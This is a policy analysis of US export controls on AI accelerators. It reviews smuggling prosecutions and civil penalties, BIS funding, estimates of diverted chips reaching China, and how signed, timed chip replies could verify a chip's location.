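Public accounts rarely explain what first made investigators suspicious, so the last column gives the event or evidence they do mention. Entries about defendants who have not pleaded guilty are allegations.

| Case | Goods | Declared buyer or destination | US licence needed for it then? | Check that failed | How it came to light, or evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
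| Super Micro, New York | Servers | A company in South-East Asia | Probably not | Seller's customer check and audit | Messages and warehouse video |
| Megaspeed orders, New York | Servers | Shao's companies and a Japanese company | Not for an ordinary Japanese buyer | Seller's hold on Megaspeed | Commerce investigation, then text messages |
| Lui, Los Angeles | Servers | Third countries, including Malaysia | Not for Malaysia | Export documents | Wire payments |
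| Geng and Yang, Los Angeles | Loose GPUs | Singapore and Malaysia | No | Export documents | Payments from China, and a missing buyer |
| Houston | Loose GPUs | US customers, Taiwan and Thailand | No | Sellers' checks and product labels | Shipping records and false labels |
| Tampa | Loose GPUs | A Florida company, then Malaysia and Thailand | No | Seller's check, if the seller was honest | Wire payments, and a shipment that agents stopped |
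| Keelung, Taiwan | Servers | – | Charged in Taiwan | Customs control | – |
| Singapore | Servers | The buyer itself, as end user | No | Suppliers' end-user statements | Anonymous tip |

The answer for Super Micro is "probably not" because the buyer's country and ownership are unknown. Prosecutors have not named the country, and exports to a few South-East Asian countries in Country Group D:1, such as Vietnam, did require a licence. A buyer with a Chinese parent company would also have needed one wherever it was. The same applies to the other foreign buyers.

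The larger American cases by value involve servers, while the smaller ones involve loose GPUs. Servers are harder to smuggle, since one weighs over 100 kilograms and a single GPU fits in a suitcase, but smugglers apparently managed to move them by lorry in unmarked boxes. A customer in China who wants to run a large model needs complete machines with fast connections between the chips, and server builders sell them in that form.

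Most of the evidence comes from messages, bank records and cameras rather than export records, so the ruling on excluded evidence could be important. EconoTimes names neither the court nor the case, so it is impossible to judge how much the ruling damaged the prosecution. When a court excludes the contents of a phone, prosecutors may be left with invoices showing where the goods were supposed to go, but little evidence that the defendant knew they were going elsewhere. Cases involving mislabelled crates are easier to prosecute because the false label remains available as evidence.

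### Whether any case turned on a gap in the legal tests

The defendants in these cases allegedly lied about the buyer, the destination or the goods. On the true facts, the exports to China required a licence, so none of the cases seems to have depended on a gap in classification, the *de minimis* rule or the FDP rules.

The chips in these cases were straightforward to classify. Freifeld (2026), in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, reports that the first New York indictment identified B200s, H100s, H200s and servers containing them as items on the US control list. Even the slowest of these chips has more than three times the TPP threshold for 3A090.a. The A100s in the Tampa case are just above that threshold. The Houston case comes nearest to a classification problem, because false labels hid the chips from anyone who might have classified them correctly.

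Jurisdiction was also easy to establish. Most of the American cases concern goods that left the United States, so prosecutors do not have to show which machines TSMC used or what share of a server's value is American. The Justice Department describes the $510 million of Super Micro servers as assembled in the United States. It may have chosen to specify this because only "many" of the $2.5 billion of servers were assembled there, and for the rest prosecutors might have needed evidence about a foreign factory.

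The FDP rule would probably have covered those too, because even its narrower 2024 version applied to servers that the seller knew were going to China. No one in these cases is alleged to have relied on the *de minimis* limit, for example by buying hospital scanners for the chips inside them.

Prosecutions are a biased sample for finding legal gaps, since someone who uses a gap breaks no law. A Chinese retailer that bought H20s before April 2025 or rented H100s in Malaysia does not appear in a smuggling case. The cases therefore show that the tests covered the smuggling that investigators found, but they provide little evidence about lawful purchases of nearly as much computing power. Even the case of the dies that TSMC made for Sophgo, where the speed of the product mattered, depended on what a customer told the foundry.

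The cases expose a weakness in how licence requirements vary by country. Exports to ordinary local buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Taiwan and Japan did not need a licence, so BIS had no opportunity to examine the buyer before the goods left. A false destination was therefore enough to avoid review of a sale that BIS would probably have refused.

### What the November 2026 rule would have changed

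BIS has since closed part of this gap with its licence requirement for five countries. Applied to the declared facts in the cases, the new requirement gives mixed results:

- Lui's alleged shipments through Kuala Lumpur would need a licence, as would those in the earlier Los Angeles case and the Tampa shipments through Malaysia and Thailand.
- The South-East Asian company in the Super Micro case would need one if it was in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand.
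- The Japanese company that Liaw allegedly proposed for Megaspeed would not, and neither would the buyers in Taiwan that the Houston defendants allegedly named.
- A sale from one American company to another still involves no export, so nobody would apply for a licence at that stage.

A licence requirement does not stop a dishonest buyer from lying. The alleged conspirators in the Super Micro case had false documents for the compliance team and could have sent the same ones to BIS. But under a licence requirement they would have to deceive BIS as well, and do so before the export was approved. BIS could ask to see the data centre before approving $2.5 billion of servers, and a buyer without one would have to fake the building as well as the servers.

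The drawback is that honest buyers in the same countries have to wait while BIS reviews them. Because Malaysia and Singapore appear repeatedly as transit points, a review there is easier to justify than a worldwide requirement. But smugglers choose a country partly because exports to it need no licence, and the alleged use of a Japanese company suggests that they can switch countries quickly.

These cases make the exemption for American-owned buyers look more doubtful. BIS presumably trusts a company with a US headquarters because American courts and investigators can reach it. That did not prevent the cases involving Janford Realtor, Hao Global, ALX Solutions and Earthmade Computer, all of them American companies, though the authorities did reach them. A similar firm with an office in Kuala Lumpur might qualify for the exemption on paper, as long as someone reported the shipment. BIS would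 then have a record of the sale, which is better than nothing, but the record would come from the same kind of company that allegedly falsified records in these cases.

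## What the enforcement record can and cannot show

Besides the smuggling prosecutions, the public record includes civil cases, in which BIS can fine a company without proving a crime, usually through a settlement. Its largest civil penalty depended on the FDP rule, which the smuggling cases hardly involve.

### Seagate and the tools on the production line

Seagate, a US maker of hard disk drives, sold Huawei about 7.4 million foreign-made drives worth $1.1 billion between August 2020 and September 2021. In April 2023 it agreed to pay $300 million for making these sales without a licence. *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023) lists 429 violations. Seagate also accepted several years of audits and a five-year export ban, which BIS suspended as long as the company kept to the terms. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) calls the case one of the first major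 actions over the FDP rule.

At the time, the Huawei version of the rule applied if the seller knew that a listed Huawei company was a party to the transaction and the item came from a foreign plant whose essential equipment derived from certain US technology or software. Nobody could dispute that Seagate knew Huawei was a party, because it had announced in September 2020 that it would keep supplying Huawei and later signed an agreement that named it Huawei's "strategic supplier".

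The dispute was about the second element. Seagate argued that the rule did not cover its drives because they were not the direct product of US equipment. BIS read the rule more broadly. John Sonderman, then its director of export enforcement, told companies selling to such customers to evaluate their "entire manufacturing process" and find out whether anyone had used US technology to build the essential tools. On that reading, the rule covers a drive if even one essential machine used to make it was built with US technology, even if the other machines were Asian.

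BIS would presumably read the rule the same way for a server. But Seagate settled and admitted the conduct, so no judge decided whether BIS's reading was right.

The case is also poor evidence of how well BIS finds hidden sales, because Seagate had publicly announced its plans. It is better evidence that the rule influences large companies, since the only two other makers of hard disk drives promptly stopped selling to Huawei, more than two years before BIS fined anyone.

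### The other large settlements

The later settlements have different legal bases:

| Company | Penalty | Goods | Buyer | Why US law covered the goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | $300 million | Hard disk drives | Huawei | FDP rule |
| Cadence, 2025 | $95 million to BIS, over $140 million in all | Chip-design tools | A Chinese military university and others | Apparently US origin |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | $252.5 million | Chipmaking equipment | SMIC, a Chinese foundry | US origin |
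| Bosch, 2026 | $36 million | Goods and software | Huawei | US origin, US content or the FDP rule |

Cadence sells the kind of design software that can bring a foreign-made chip under the FDP rule, but its case was about who received the software. According to BIS, Cadence admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary knowingly transferred technology to organisations on the Entity List that develop supercomputers for China's military. The company also pleaded guilty to a criminal conspiracy charge, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

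The Applied Materials case is the one most closely related to the *de minimis* rule. The company had been building ion implanters for SMIC in Massachusetts. In September 2020, when BIS told the company that these sales needed a licence, the company sped up a plan to finish the machines in South Korea. Its trade staff believed the work there "substantially transformed" the machines into foreign products with too little US content for US export rules to apply.

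BIS rejected this in its *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*. Substantial transformation is a customs test that does not appear in the EAR, and hours of labour abroad do not affect a product's origin. BIS treats a machine as American if production begins in the United States and the later work abroad adds few or no foreign parts. The *de minimis* rule was therefore "inapplicable", and BIS called its discussion of the rule "purely informative". According to BIS's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026), the fine was its second-highest ever and equalled the statutory maximum of twice the value of the goods. At twice the value of its goods, Seagate could have faced a fine of about $2.2 billion.

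BIS will probably treat a server as American if its builder starts it in California for a particular customer and sends it to Taiwan with a kit of parts for finishing. It may do so even if the kit contains accelerators from Taiwan, because the kits that Applied Materials shipped from Massachusetts also contained foreign parts.

The $36 million penalty on Bosch, a German company, equals half the value of its sales to Huawei between 2020 and 2024, according to Morales (2026), *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*. The case could be a second large penalty under the FDP rule or a first under the *de minimis* rule, but the buyer's identity and the seller's nationality are not enough to tell which.

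None of the three American settlements depends on a *de minimis* percentage, and BIS does not seem to have published any penalty over an accelerator built into another company's product. The dies that TSMC made for Sophgo are the obvious candidate for an FDP penalty involving accelerators, but they do not seem to have led to one. Manufacturers do not have to report their *de minimis* calculations for hardware, so BIS would see few mistakes even if they were common. The lack of *de minimis* cases is therefore not evidence that manufacturers calculate correctly.

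### BIS's money and staff

BIS had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal year 2025, judging by the comparison in Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). Congress added $44 million for 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee, bringing the budget to $235 million. The administration asked for $450 million for 2027.

ARI (2026), an advocacy group, urged both appropriations committees to fund the request. The House Appropriations Committee included the full amount, an increase of 91.5%, in its bill and approved the bill by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026).

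Congress had not granted the money by 8 December 2026, more than two months into the fiscal year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) keeps agencies funded at their 2026 rates until 11 December, with exceptions for projects such as the next census. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026) announced a further stopgap that gives full-year funding only to the legislature, military construction and veterans' affairs. BIS is therefore likely to start 2027 on roughly its 2026 budget.

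The White House has reportedly suggested a stopgap until 31 March, halfway through the fiscal year (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Even if BIS then received the full amount, it would have six months to recruit and train people with it.

Meanwhile, BIS's workload has grown. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) writes that the November rule places significantly more scrutiny on sales to foreign data centres. BIS has to review licence applications for five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, and each application is useful only if someone checks the buyer's claims.

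BIS has few people in the region to do that. In 2024 it reportedly had one export control officer for all of South-East Asia and Australia. Its roughly 1,500 end-use checks a year cover every kind of product worldwide. About 80% of the Russia-related checks that auditors reviewed were favourable. BIS does not publish a comparable figure for AI servers, so nobody outside the government can say how often its officers look for a server or how often the server is missing.

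More money would not automatically fix this. If BIS doubled its checks in China and Hong Kong, it would still make only one for every 7,300 exports. It would gain more from choosing better which shipments to check than from checking more of them. Avellar and Grunewald blame both a small budget and outdated technology for BIS's difficulties, and think even $450 million would not fully close its resource gap.

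### How many accelerators reach China

*Tracking AI Chips*, a report from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, calls diversion to China "indisputable" but says its exact volume is unknown. Several research groups have tried to estimate that volume.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the first detailed estimate of AI chip smuggling to China. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, who also works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), wrote the paper. They combined press reports with a model of the Chinese resale market that multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year.

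As another check, CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers gave a figure, the average stock was about 1,200 GPUs for a server listing and 400 for a card listing. That implied about 100,000 H100s in stock in December 2024, though CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Two sellers may advertise the same servers, and a seller may advertise servers it only hopes to obtain. The stock on one day also doesn't measure how many chips are smuggled in a year.

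The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group, converts chips into H100-equivalents by their dense 8-bit speed. Its figures imply that a B200 counts as about 2.5. It estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI computing power there. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI's comparison also includes an estimate by an analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter:

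| Estimate, in H100-equivalents | 2024 | 2025 | Total by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI made two estimates and blended them. For the diversion estimate, it collected public allegations covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents, reduced that total to allow for false claims and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. The resulting median was 530,000. For the resale estimate, it used a model like CNAS's, with 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, and got a median of 700,000.

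The diversion estimate depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. Epoch AI's median rate is about 25%, chosen partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. At that rate, the estimated total of 530,000 H100-equivalents implies that investigators and journalists had found about 130,000 that reached China. If they had found the same number at a detection rate of 10%, the total would be 1.3 million; at 80%, it would be about 160,000. Epoch AI says the evidence doesn't allow it to choose between those two rates with confidence.

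Two cases also account for almost 90% of the allegedly diverted computing power. Epoch AI counts 141,000 H100-equivalents for Super Micro and 111,000 for Megaspeed. It based the Megaspeed figure on the GPUs unaccounted for in press reports, which said that the company had imported at least 136,000 and that Nvidia could find only about 86,000. The missing 50,000 may be in China, in a warehouse, or in a data centre that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI treated the two cases as separate, but prosecutors have since alleged that some of the Super Micro defendants were supplying Megaspeed, so the figures may overlap.

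The agreement between the three groups is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took many of its resale assumptions from the same model. Epoch AI's two estimates also share some cases. Averaging them produces a narrower range than either has alone, which would be justified if their errors were independent. If the same bad assumption affects both, the real uncertainty is wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

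Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes a September 2026 analysis that compares two governments' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Selling controlled chips is legal in China, so an importer there has less reason to lie to customs than the exporter in Malaysia. At $300,000 to $500,000 per eight-chip server, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 51,000 to 85,000 accelerators. But countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons. For example, China may list a server assembled in Malaysia as Malaysian even if it arrived from Singapore.

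These estimates leave out computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. They also seem to leave out the dies TSMC made for Huawei, since Epoch AI's cases involve Nvidia chips. By the reported count, those dies would equal about 790,000 H100s on paper, more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggled finished chips.

### Charged shipments beside the estimate

This table counts both the prosecuted cases and the estimated total in H100-equivalents shipped in 2024 and 2025, so that they can be compared. It uses Epoch AI's figures for each case. The narrow count includes only what prosecutors have specifically alleged or a defendant has admitted. For Super Micro, that is $510 million of the $2.5 billion of servers, or about 29,000 H100-equivalents (141,000 × 510 ÷ 2,500). The wide count includes everything the accused buyers obtained.

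| Case | Narrow count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 29,000 | 141,000 |
| Hao Global, Houston | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | 100 | 100 |
| Singapore fraud cases | 0 | 15,600 |
| Total | About 32,000 | About 160,000 |
| Share of Epoch AI's 660,000 | 5% | 24% |

The narrow count excludes the Singapore cases because nobody has shown publicly that those servers went to China. Neither count includes Greg Lui's alleged shipments, which the Justice Department values at more than $300 million. Those shipments would add about 17,000 H100-equivalents if they all moved before 2026 and cost about the same as the Super Micro servers.

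The wide count is probably nearer the truth, because prosecutors allege that most of the Super Micro buyer's servers went to China. But the share covered also depends on the total diverted, and could be anywhere from 2% (the narrow count, if the total was 1.6 million) to 55% (the wide count, if it was 290,000). That range is too wide to show whether enforcement is working.

The 24% in the table does not confirm Epoch AI's assumed detection rate of about 25%. Epoch AI used that rate to help produce the 660,000 total, so dividing the known cases by the total partly reproduces the assumption.

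The wide count depends just as much on when prosecutors file charges. At the end of 2025, they had not yet charged anyone in the Super Micro case, so the wide count in the same table would have been about 19,000, or 3% of the total. Three months later the share was 24%, although the shipments had taken place the year before and the amount of smuggling in those years had not changed.

### Why more cases can mean different things

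The number of smuggling cases can double without more chips reaching China. Suppose that smugglers send 100 shipments there in a year, investigators detect 20 and prosecutors bring cases over 10 of those. The next year there would be 20 cases if smugglers sent 200 shipments and the rates of detection and prosecution stayed the same. There would also be 20 if smugglers again sent 100 shipments but investigators detected 40 and prosecutors still acted on half, or if investigators again detected 20 and prosecutors had time to act on all of them.

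There is some evidence for all three. Epoch AI's estimate rises by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025 when measured in chips, from 169,000 to 280,000, but triples when measured in computing power because more of the later chips were B200s and B300s. Epoch AI attributes part of the increase to the April 2025 restriction on the H20, which gave Chinese buyers more reason to look for smuggled chips.

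Detection may have improved too. The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) attributes the departments' interest in Megaspeed in 2024 to "proactive monitoring". A single successful case can also reveal years of earlier shipments, because investigators get access to a smuggler's messages and bank records.

The clearest evidence is that the government is putting more effort into enforcement. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes a Commerce Department that emphasises enforcement and engages less with industry. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* finds that penalties are rising while government training has slowed. Less training could lead to more violations, especially by small companies that misunderstand the rules. The Justice Department has also changed how it rewards cooperation. Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination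 Under New Policy* reports that Bosch was the first company to avoid prosecution under the new policy. If that encourages other companies to confess, the number of cases will rise even if smuggling does not.

There is reason to be cautious about the government's own totals. The joint statement counts 17 defendants in six investigations, while EconoTimes counted 14 in five. The statement also claims an "eighteen-fold increase" in penalties over the Biden administration, without explaining the measure. The figure almost certainly doesn't compare total penalties, because BIS fined Seagate $300 million under President Biden, and eighteen times that fine alone would be $5.4 billion. The Cadence, Applied Materials and Bosch penalties in the table above total about $384 million.

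### Underfunded or too late

On one reading of this record, the rules are sound and BIS lacks the means to enforce them. The smuggling cases mostly involved goods the rules already covered, and the smugglers succeeded because nobody looked closely enough at the buyer. BIS's 2026 budget is less than a tenth of what one buyer in the Super Micro case spent on servers. The extra $215 million would be less than half the value of the servers that prosecutors say went to China in about three weeks.

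The other reading is that prosecutions after the fact cannot keep pace with diversion, however much money BIS has. Prosecutors brought the Super Micro charges quickly, about ten months after those three weeks of shipments. The Seagate penalty came about 19 months after the last sale, and the Applied Materials penalty about 43 months after the last attempted shipment. Investigators opened the Megaspeed inquiry in 2024, but the first charges over its orders came in December 2026. At Epoch AI's estimated rate for 2025, some 400,000 H100-equivalents would reach China in ten months. A conviction does not recover those chips, and a new generation may be on sale before the trial.

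Fines also deter some sellers much better than others. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips resell for roughly 1.5 to 2 times their original price, so a smuggler can gain 50% to 100% of the purchase price before expenses. The maximum civil penalty is usually twice the value of the transaction. If BIS catches a quarter of the sales and always imposes the maximum, the expected fine is 0.25 × 2 = 50% of their value, which only equals the smaller gain. BIS would have to catch more than half of the sales for the expected fine to exceed the larger gain.

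The calculation is different for an established company. BIS estimated that Seagate's penalty was more than twice its profit on the Huawei sales, so the profit was under 14% of the value of those sales. At that margin, the maximum fine would outweigh the profit if BIS caught about 7% of sales. A company like Seagate also has a reputation and lawful business to lose. Hao Global had virtually no assets, so a larger fine would have made little difference to it. Prison is a stronger deterrent for the people behind such a company, but only if they stay within reach of US courts.

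So each reading is right about different sellers. Civil penalties probably keep most large manufacturers complying with the rules. The underfunding argument is convincing for checks on buyers, where an extra officer can stop a sale before it happens, but less so for prosecutions of shell companies. The November 2026 rule makes funding more important because it shifts more of BIS's work to before the servers leave, and a licensing officer with no time to check a buyer only delays the shipment.

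### Data that would separate the two readings

A random sample would be the most useful new evidence. BIS could take delivery lists from Nvidia and the server builders, draw 300 servers by serial number and check where each one is. If 3% of the servers on the lists were in China, BIS should find about nine of the 300 missing. If it found none missing, the true share would probably be below 1%. At the $3,000 a visit that Grunewald assumes for private auditors, the 300 visits would cost about $900,000. BIS's present checks can't be used to estimate this share because they target suspicious shipments.

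Repeating the sample each year would test both readings. If the missing share fell as BIS's budget grew, that would support the view that a lack of money was the problem. If BIS brought twice as many cases and the share stayed the same, prosecutions would probably be having little effect on the trade.

The government already has some of the other data. BIS could publish how many checks on advanced chips it made in each country, what they found and how much staff time they took. If it doubled its checks in Malaysia and found twice as many violations, a lot of diversion had probably been going undetected. If it found hardly any more, it may already have been catching most of the violations that inspections can find. For each closed case, it would help to know when the chips moved, what first raised suspicion and how many were recovered.

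Prices in China would help too. If enforcement made smuggling harder, the markup on smuggled chips should rise. But the markup would also rise if Chinese demand grew, and fall if BIS licensed more H200s, so researchers would need to compare it with the volume of legal sales.

Congress can obtain at least the government's part of this information. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the Commerce Department to give information it has obtained under the regulations to the chair or senior minority member of the responsible committee if either requests it. In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren used that power to demand documents about enforcement and a possible gap in the foundry rule (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute*, 2026). A similar request could cover check results and shipment dates, though the Act limits what the committee may make public.

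## How a chip can help prove where it is

Checking a random sample of 300 servers could take 300 visits. If an accelerator is running and connected to the internet, a remote check can provide some of the same information in a few thousandths of a second. The chip signs a message in a way no other chip can, and a server at a known location times the reply.

### The signed reply

The signature comes from attestation, which an inspector can also use on site to tell a real chip from a fake. The manufacturer certifies a public key that matches the chip's secret key, and anyone can use the public key to check the chip's signatures but not to make them. In a remote check, software on the server passes the verifier's random number, called a nonce, to the chip. The chip signs the nonce together with measurements of its firmware and settings, and the verifier compares the measurements with those of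 genuine firmware.

The instructions in Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* use a 32-byte nonce, one of 2²⁵⁶ possible numbers. Intel (2026) lists the H100 and B200 among the chips its attestation service supports.

Chipmakers developed attestation mainly for cloud customers who want to know that a rented machine is protecting their data. A valid reply shows that a particular chip, running particular firmware, signed it after the verifier sent the nonce. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) points out that the reply does not show where the chip was. A B200 gives the same kind of reply in Johor as in Shenzhen. The reply also does not identify who owns or rents the chip.

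### Turning a delay into a distance

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. The time between the challenge and the signed reply therefore limits how far away the chip can be:

Maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

Suppose a timing server in Singapore, called a landmark, sends a chip a nonce and gets a valid signature back 4 milliseconds later. Half of that is 2 milliseconds, so the chip is within about 400 kilometres of the server. This limit holds even if the outward and return routes differ, because both have to fit into the 4 milliseconds.

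Radio and laser links through air or space are faster than fibre, so the verifier can allow for them by using the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. This raises the limit on the chip's distance to 600 kilometres. Hainan, in southern China, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a round trip takes at least 20 milliseconds by fibre or 13 in a vacuum. The chip was therefore not in China when it signed.

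The reply doesn't show that the chip is in Singapore, though. Kuala Lumpur is only about 300 kilometres away, and the 400-kilometre circle also covers part of Sumatra. If a licence names a data centre in Johor, a 4-millisecond reply could come from there or from many other buildings in three countries.

The landmark does the timing, so the chip needs no accurate clock. However, the time the chip takes to sign counts as travel time. If signing takes 10 milliseconds, a chip in the next room could appear to be 1,000 kilometres away. The verifier can subtract at most the fastest possible signing time, because subtracting more would make a chip that signed faster than expected seem closer than it was.

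Internet routes add more delay. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes a message from Moscow to New York that went through Stockholm and Munich and travelled 11,050 kilometres instead of 7,500. It also gives average round-trip times of about 356 milliseconds from Seoul to Shanghai and 349 from Seoul to Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is.

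These delays, and any the owner adds on purpose, can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never closer, because no signal travels faster than light. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one is poor evidence of where it is.

### Sites near a border

To rule out China, a landmark has to receive the reply sooner than one could arrive from the nearest point in China. The distances here are approximate and in a straight line:

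| Landmark | Distance to mainland China or Hainan | Slowest useful reply, by fibre | Slowest useful reply, in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Osaka | 1,000 km | 10 ms | 6.7 ms |
| Taipei | 170 km | 1.7 ms | 1.1 ms |
| Hanoi | 140 km | 1.4 ms | 0.9 ms |

The Vietnamese city of Lang Son is about 130 kilometres from Hanoi, and Pingxiang, just across the border in China, is about 150. A signal from a data centre in Lang Son would take at least 1.3 milliseconds to travel to a landmark in Hanoi and back, compared with 1.5 from Pingxiang. A winding cable could easily add the 0.2 milliseconds that separate them, so timing from this landmark could not reliably show which of the two cities a chip was in.

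A landmark in Lang Son would be better. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that a very close landmark can give very high precision. But Pingxiang is less than 30 kilometres from Lang Son, so to rule out Pingxiang, the reply would have to arrive within about 0.3 milliseconds, including the time to sign. At that range, the chip's signing speed may matter more than the distance.

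Location checks are easier in the countries where BIS is most worried about diversion. None of the five it named in November 2026 borders China, and even Bangkok is more than 800 kilometres away.

### The 2024 proposal

In their April 2024 IAPS paper, Brass and Aarne proposed using this method on AI chips. Researchers had already timed replies to check whether cloud companies kept data in the country they had promised. Most of that work assumed an operator who wanted to cut costs, and who would be less determined to defeat the check than a smuggler with $500 million of servers.

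According to the proposal, finding a chip that could be anywhere takes many landmarks and a good model of how delay relates to distance in each region, but showing that a chip is outside a restricted country can take just one landmark, if the landmark is close enough. Brass and Aarne thought such checks would need a few dozen landmarks at most to work worldwide, and that chip designers should probably add the feature as soon as possible.

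Real delays between cities illustrate the method. A signal from a chip in Tokyo reaches a landmark in Osaka in 4.665 milliseconds one way, which puts the chip within 933 kilometres of Osaka and rules out China. If someone moves the chip to Shanghai, the one-way time rises to 24.24 milliseconds and the limit to 4,848 kilometres. A circle of that radius around Osaka contains much of China but also all of Japan, so the slow reply is only a reason for an investigator to look more closely at the chip.

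The Tokyo result also assumes that the signal travelled by fibre. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit is 1,400 kilometres, which includes north-eastern China and extends roughly to Shanghai. IAPS acknowledges the problem. Based on some trials with real delays, Brass and Aarne expected that chips in permitted places might fail to prove their location more than half the time if the check used the vacuum speed. More landmarks would help. A landmark in Tokyo would probably get a reply in a millisecond or two, which would rule out China at either speed.

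### What tests have measured

According to Avellar and Grunewald, a rudimentary version already works on Nvidia's H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that the demonstration used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial service, as landmarks. Neither source gives the size of the location error, so the prototype shows that existing chips can take part in such a check, but not how precisely it locates them.

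The best recent figures come from Alpay and Alpay, who tested rented GPUs. In two tests, they used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measuring devices, to time replies from the machines that held the GPUs. In another, they timed messages from a rented machine to distant landmarks.

| Test | Devices or landmarks that answered | Limit set by the closest one | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200, RIPE Atlas | 169 | 79 km | Within 44 km of the claimed site |
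| V100 (an older Nvidia GPU), RIPE Atlas | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km of the claimed site |
| GPU said to be in Sofia, distant landmarks | 30 | 3,168 km | Could not exclude Reykjavik |

The B200 result was so precise because one device got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds. No device was as close to the V100. Precision depended mostly on the distance to the nearest landmark, so even a large network can perform badly in a region where it has few landmarks.

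In the B200 test, the landmarks timed replies from an open connection point on the host machine, so the 44 kilometres applies to the location of whatever answered there. The researchers identified the GPU separately, from small differences in how long its parts take to reach memory. They argue that this ties the GPU to the location, but the landmarks did not time that measurement. None of these tests timed signed replies. Timing a reply signed by the chip would give better evidence, though the time taken to sign could make the distance limit looser.

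Earlier research on ordinary computers had similar results. An unsigned technical outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, cites a European study that used 80 landmarks and had a median error under 100 kilometres, and an American study that used 450 landmarks and had similar precision. IAPS cites a method with a median error below 10 kilometres where landmarks are plentiful. Half of the estimates are worse than the median, and some may be much worse. For export enforcement, the size of the worst errors near a border matters more than the median.

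The unsigned outline suggests two ways to reduce errors. Each landmark sends about 20 messages in a row and keeps the fastest reply, since congestion can only add time. The verifier then compares results over hours or days and flags a chip only if suspicious readings persist.

### Satellites, internet addresses and inventory software

Satellite positioning can be accurate to about three metres in good conditions, but its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre. The signals are also easy to fake, because ordinary GPS carries no digital signature. IAPS describes how researchers in Texas used fake GPS signals to steer a yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong.

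Europe's Galileo satellites offer signals that a receiver can authenticate. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists this service among those that may be harder to fake. A data centre would need an antenna with a view of the sky. The signals would show only the antenna's position, so the verifier would still need evidence that the accelerator was at the same site. Satellite positioning could therefore supplement a timed reply at a place like Lang Son, but not replace it.

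An internet address is easy to look up, but it shows only where a network operator says its connection is. A virtual private network can change the apparent country by sending traffic through a computer elsewhere. An address is still useful as supporting evidence. In the Sofia test, the address belonged to a Bulgarian operator, which helped to rule out Reykjavik when the delays could not.

Inventory software lists an owner's chips and can help an honest owner notice a missing server. Nvidia's version is optional, as Tom's Hardware notes, so a smuggler can leave it out. CSET rates timed replies as more robust than inventory tools or other ways of locating a chip remotely.

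Unlike a timed reply, a hidden tracking device can follow a shipment while the accelerators are switched off. Crouse (2025), in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*, relays a Reuters report that US authorities put trackers in the packaging of some shipments, and sometimes inside the servers. A tracker locates only itself, so if someone unpacks the server and leaves the tracker behind, it no longer shows where the chips are.

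### When no reply comes

An accelerator needs power to sign and a network connection for the landmark to reach it. It has neither in a crate or a warehouse, so Avellar and Grunewald conclude that the method would not detect diversion in transit.

In the Super Micro case, timed replies would have shown nothing while the servers were allegedly on their way to China. The first sign would have been missing replies from servers declared as installed in South-East Asia. This would have counted as a warning only if someone had set a deadline for each new server's first reply.

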